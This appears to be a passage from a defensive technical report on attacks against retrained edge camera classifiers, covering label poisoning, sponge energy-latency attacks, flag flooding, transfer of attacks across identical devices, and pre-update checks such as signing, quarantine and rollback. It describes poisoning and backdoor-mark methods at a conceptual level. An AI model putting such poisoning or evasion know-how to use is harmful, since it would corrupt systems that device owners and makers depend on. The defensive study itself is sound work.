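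For linear models with poisoned labels, Hu and Duan proved that the remaining error is at most proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned rounds and T is the total number of rounds. If attackers keep poisoning the same share of rounds, the guarantee weakens over time because K²/T grows, from 1 with 10 poisoned rounds out of 100 to 2 with 20 out of 200. They also proved that no method of the type they studied, which limits how far each update can move the weights, can guarantee success against frequent poisoning that shifts the data. Such poisoning can look just like a legitimate change in the data, which is a serious problem for retraining on unknown attacks because a new attack also changes the data.

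### Draining the battery and flooding the reviewers

In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs designed to make a network use as much energy or time as possible. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and a sponge example can leave them fewer zeros to skip. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that their sponge examples raised energy use and delay roughly thirtyfold in language models whose weights the attacker knew, and that a single input raised a commercial translation service's response time from about one millisecond to several seconds.

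Such increases are usually more limited in image classifiers, because they run each layer once per picture. If half the activations are normally zero and the chip skips them, a sponge example can at most double the number of multiplications. It would make almost no difference on a chip that never skips zeros.

Detectors that save energy by stopping early are also vulnerable, because attackers can try to make them run every layer. Forcing RobustEdge to run all three layers on every picture would add about 0.03 watt-hours a day, or 0.3 percent, to the energy use of a camera that classifies one picture a second. According to *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), attackers who only want to drain a device may not need to hide their changes to the input.

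Poisoned retraining could make the energy drain permanent. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) found in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* that an attacker who controls a few training updates can raise a network's energy use on every input and remove almost all the savings from an accelerator. In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) tested this attack on networks that recognise physical activities from phone motion sensors, poisoning 10 or 100 percent of the training data. They reported that energy use and delay rose with the share of poisoned data, and that removing 10 percent of the network's units lowered both. Their results are weak evidence for small devices, because they used a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card and some energy readings were too small for their software to record.

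For the three-class camera, a flood of flags would be a bigger problem than sponge examples, mainly because of the time needed to review them. Suppose someone places a pattern in view that makes the detector flag every picture, at one picture a second. At five seconds each, a day's 86,400 pictures would take 120 hours to review. Uploading them would use about 0.65 watt-hours, or 6 percent of the camera's energy, and saving them each day would fill a 32 GB memory card in about a month.

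A limit of 20 reviews a day keeps the reviewer's workload manageable but can leave real attacks unnoticed. If ten of the 86,400 flagged pictures were real attacks, a reviewer checking 20 at random each day would find one about every 14 months. Grouping similar pictures would defeat a flood from a fixed pattern, but an attacker could keep changing the pattern.

### What one captured device reveals about the others

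Manufacturers usually install the same network on every device of a given model. An attacker who opens one camera can therefore develop an attack on it and use that attack on all the others. The captured camera also receives each update, so the attacker can check whether the retraining fixed the weakness or whether a poisoning attempt worked.

In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose giving each user a different version of the network. Their method, VeilNN, adds, splits and merges parts of the network and slightly changes its weights. They made attacks on one version and tried them on others. At the recommended settings, the attacks failed 49.2 percent of the time on average, ranging from 43.7 percent for PGD to 57.7 percent for FGSM.

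Attackers succeeded 80.0 percent of the time when they had the original network, from which all the versions came, and 45.5 percent of the time when they had only one device's version. The makers would therefore have to protect the original especially well. VeilNN changed accuracy on the original task by 3.29 percent on average. Zhang and colleagues report no tests on edge hardware.

In the same comparison, adversarial training stopped none of the attacks from transferring. The training can still make a picture that fools one device harder to find, but any such picture will also fool an identical device.

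Running different versions of the network on different cameras would add work to each retraining cycle, because each version would need its own detector baseline and its own test against new attacks. The makers would also learn less from pooling flagged pictures, because a picture that fools one camera may not fool another.

### Checks before installing an update

The table lists six checks and the delay each would add. The first row assumes a fleet of 100 cameras with TERMon, each attacked ten times a day.

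| Check | Risk it addresses | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| At most one example per camera | one source fills the training set | collection takes about 3 days instead of 15 hours |
| Agreement between devices | false reports from one device | until enough devices meet the same attack |
| Quarantine of new examples | recent poisoning that nobody has noticed yet | the length of the quarantine |
| Fixed, trusted test set | lower accuracy or higher energy use | nearly an hour for PGD tests on the camera |
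| Signed updates | someone replaces the weights file | almost none |
| Rollback | poisoning discovered after installation | the time needed to repeat the discarded updates |

The evidence for limiting how much data each source can contribute is mixed. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) found that attackers had to poison a large part of one training round. Altering 80 percent of the examples in half of that round's classes was much less effective than altering all of them. But in Wu and colleagues' experiments, poisoning 5 percent of a batch was enough. Wang and Feizi point out that one attacker can pose as many users, so the makers would have to tie each example to a real device.

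Requiring several devices to report the same attack makes it harder to pass off a false report as real, but an attack on a single home would never meet that requirement. If the devices train the network together, as in Lorica, the server must also limit the influence of malicious updates.

Wang and Feizi give a mathematical reason to let recent data have less influence. Their system trains a new network in each period and lets the latest few vote on every input. Suppose five networks vote, one from each of the past five months. If poisoning began this month, it can affect only one vote, so the answer stays the same if the other four agree. The attacker would have to poison the data for three months to control a majority. The guarantee depends on reliable dates, so the makers should record when each picture reached their server and not trust the camera's clock. The five networks would take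 up about 410 KB on the three-class camera and need 0.8 seconds per picture.

A trusted test set can reveal a broad loss of accuracy, and running it on the camera can reveal higher energy use or slower classification. But the test set can't reliably detect a network that fails only on pictures with an attacker's secret mark.

Anyone who can reach the memory card in Ellis's camera can replace the weights on it. A digital signature like ML Defender's would let the camera reject any file that the makers did not produce. A signature would not help if the makers trained the network on poisoned data. The camera should also check the version number, or an attacker could reinstall an old signed file that lacks the latest defences.

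Hu and Duan's results support rollback, but rollback can discard good updates along with bad ones. With TERMon on a single camera, discarding two updates based on 100 attacks each would lose about four months of collected examples. An attacker who poisoned every second update could make the system discard every update.

### Why waiting helps and hurts

Waiting gives the makers time to notice suspicious patterns and forces attackers to keep up the poisoning for longer, but it also delays the benefits of retraining. In the five-network vote, a defence against a new sticker also needs three votes, so the sticker might keep fooling the camera until the third month.

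How long the makers should wait depends partly on how common attacks are. In a camera that classifies one picture a second, an update that lowers accuracy by one percentage point causes 864 extra errors a day. Keeping the old network exposes the camera to at most ten successful attacks a day. Waiting is therefore sensible unless each attack does far more harm than an ordinary error, as it might at a road junction or a locked door.

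A good detector also makes waiting safer, because if the camera withholds its answer for every picture it flags, only the attacks the detector misses can do harm. During a 14-day quarantine with ten attacks a day, TERMon would miss about 117 attacks, feature squeezing with its strict threshold would miss 53, and AdvScan would probably miss none at its published detection rate.
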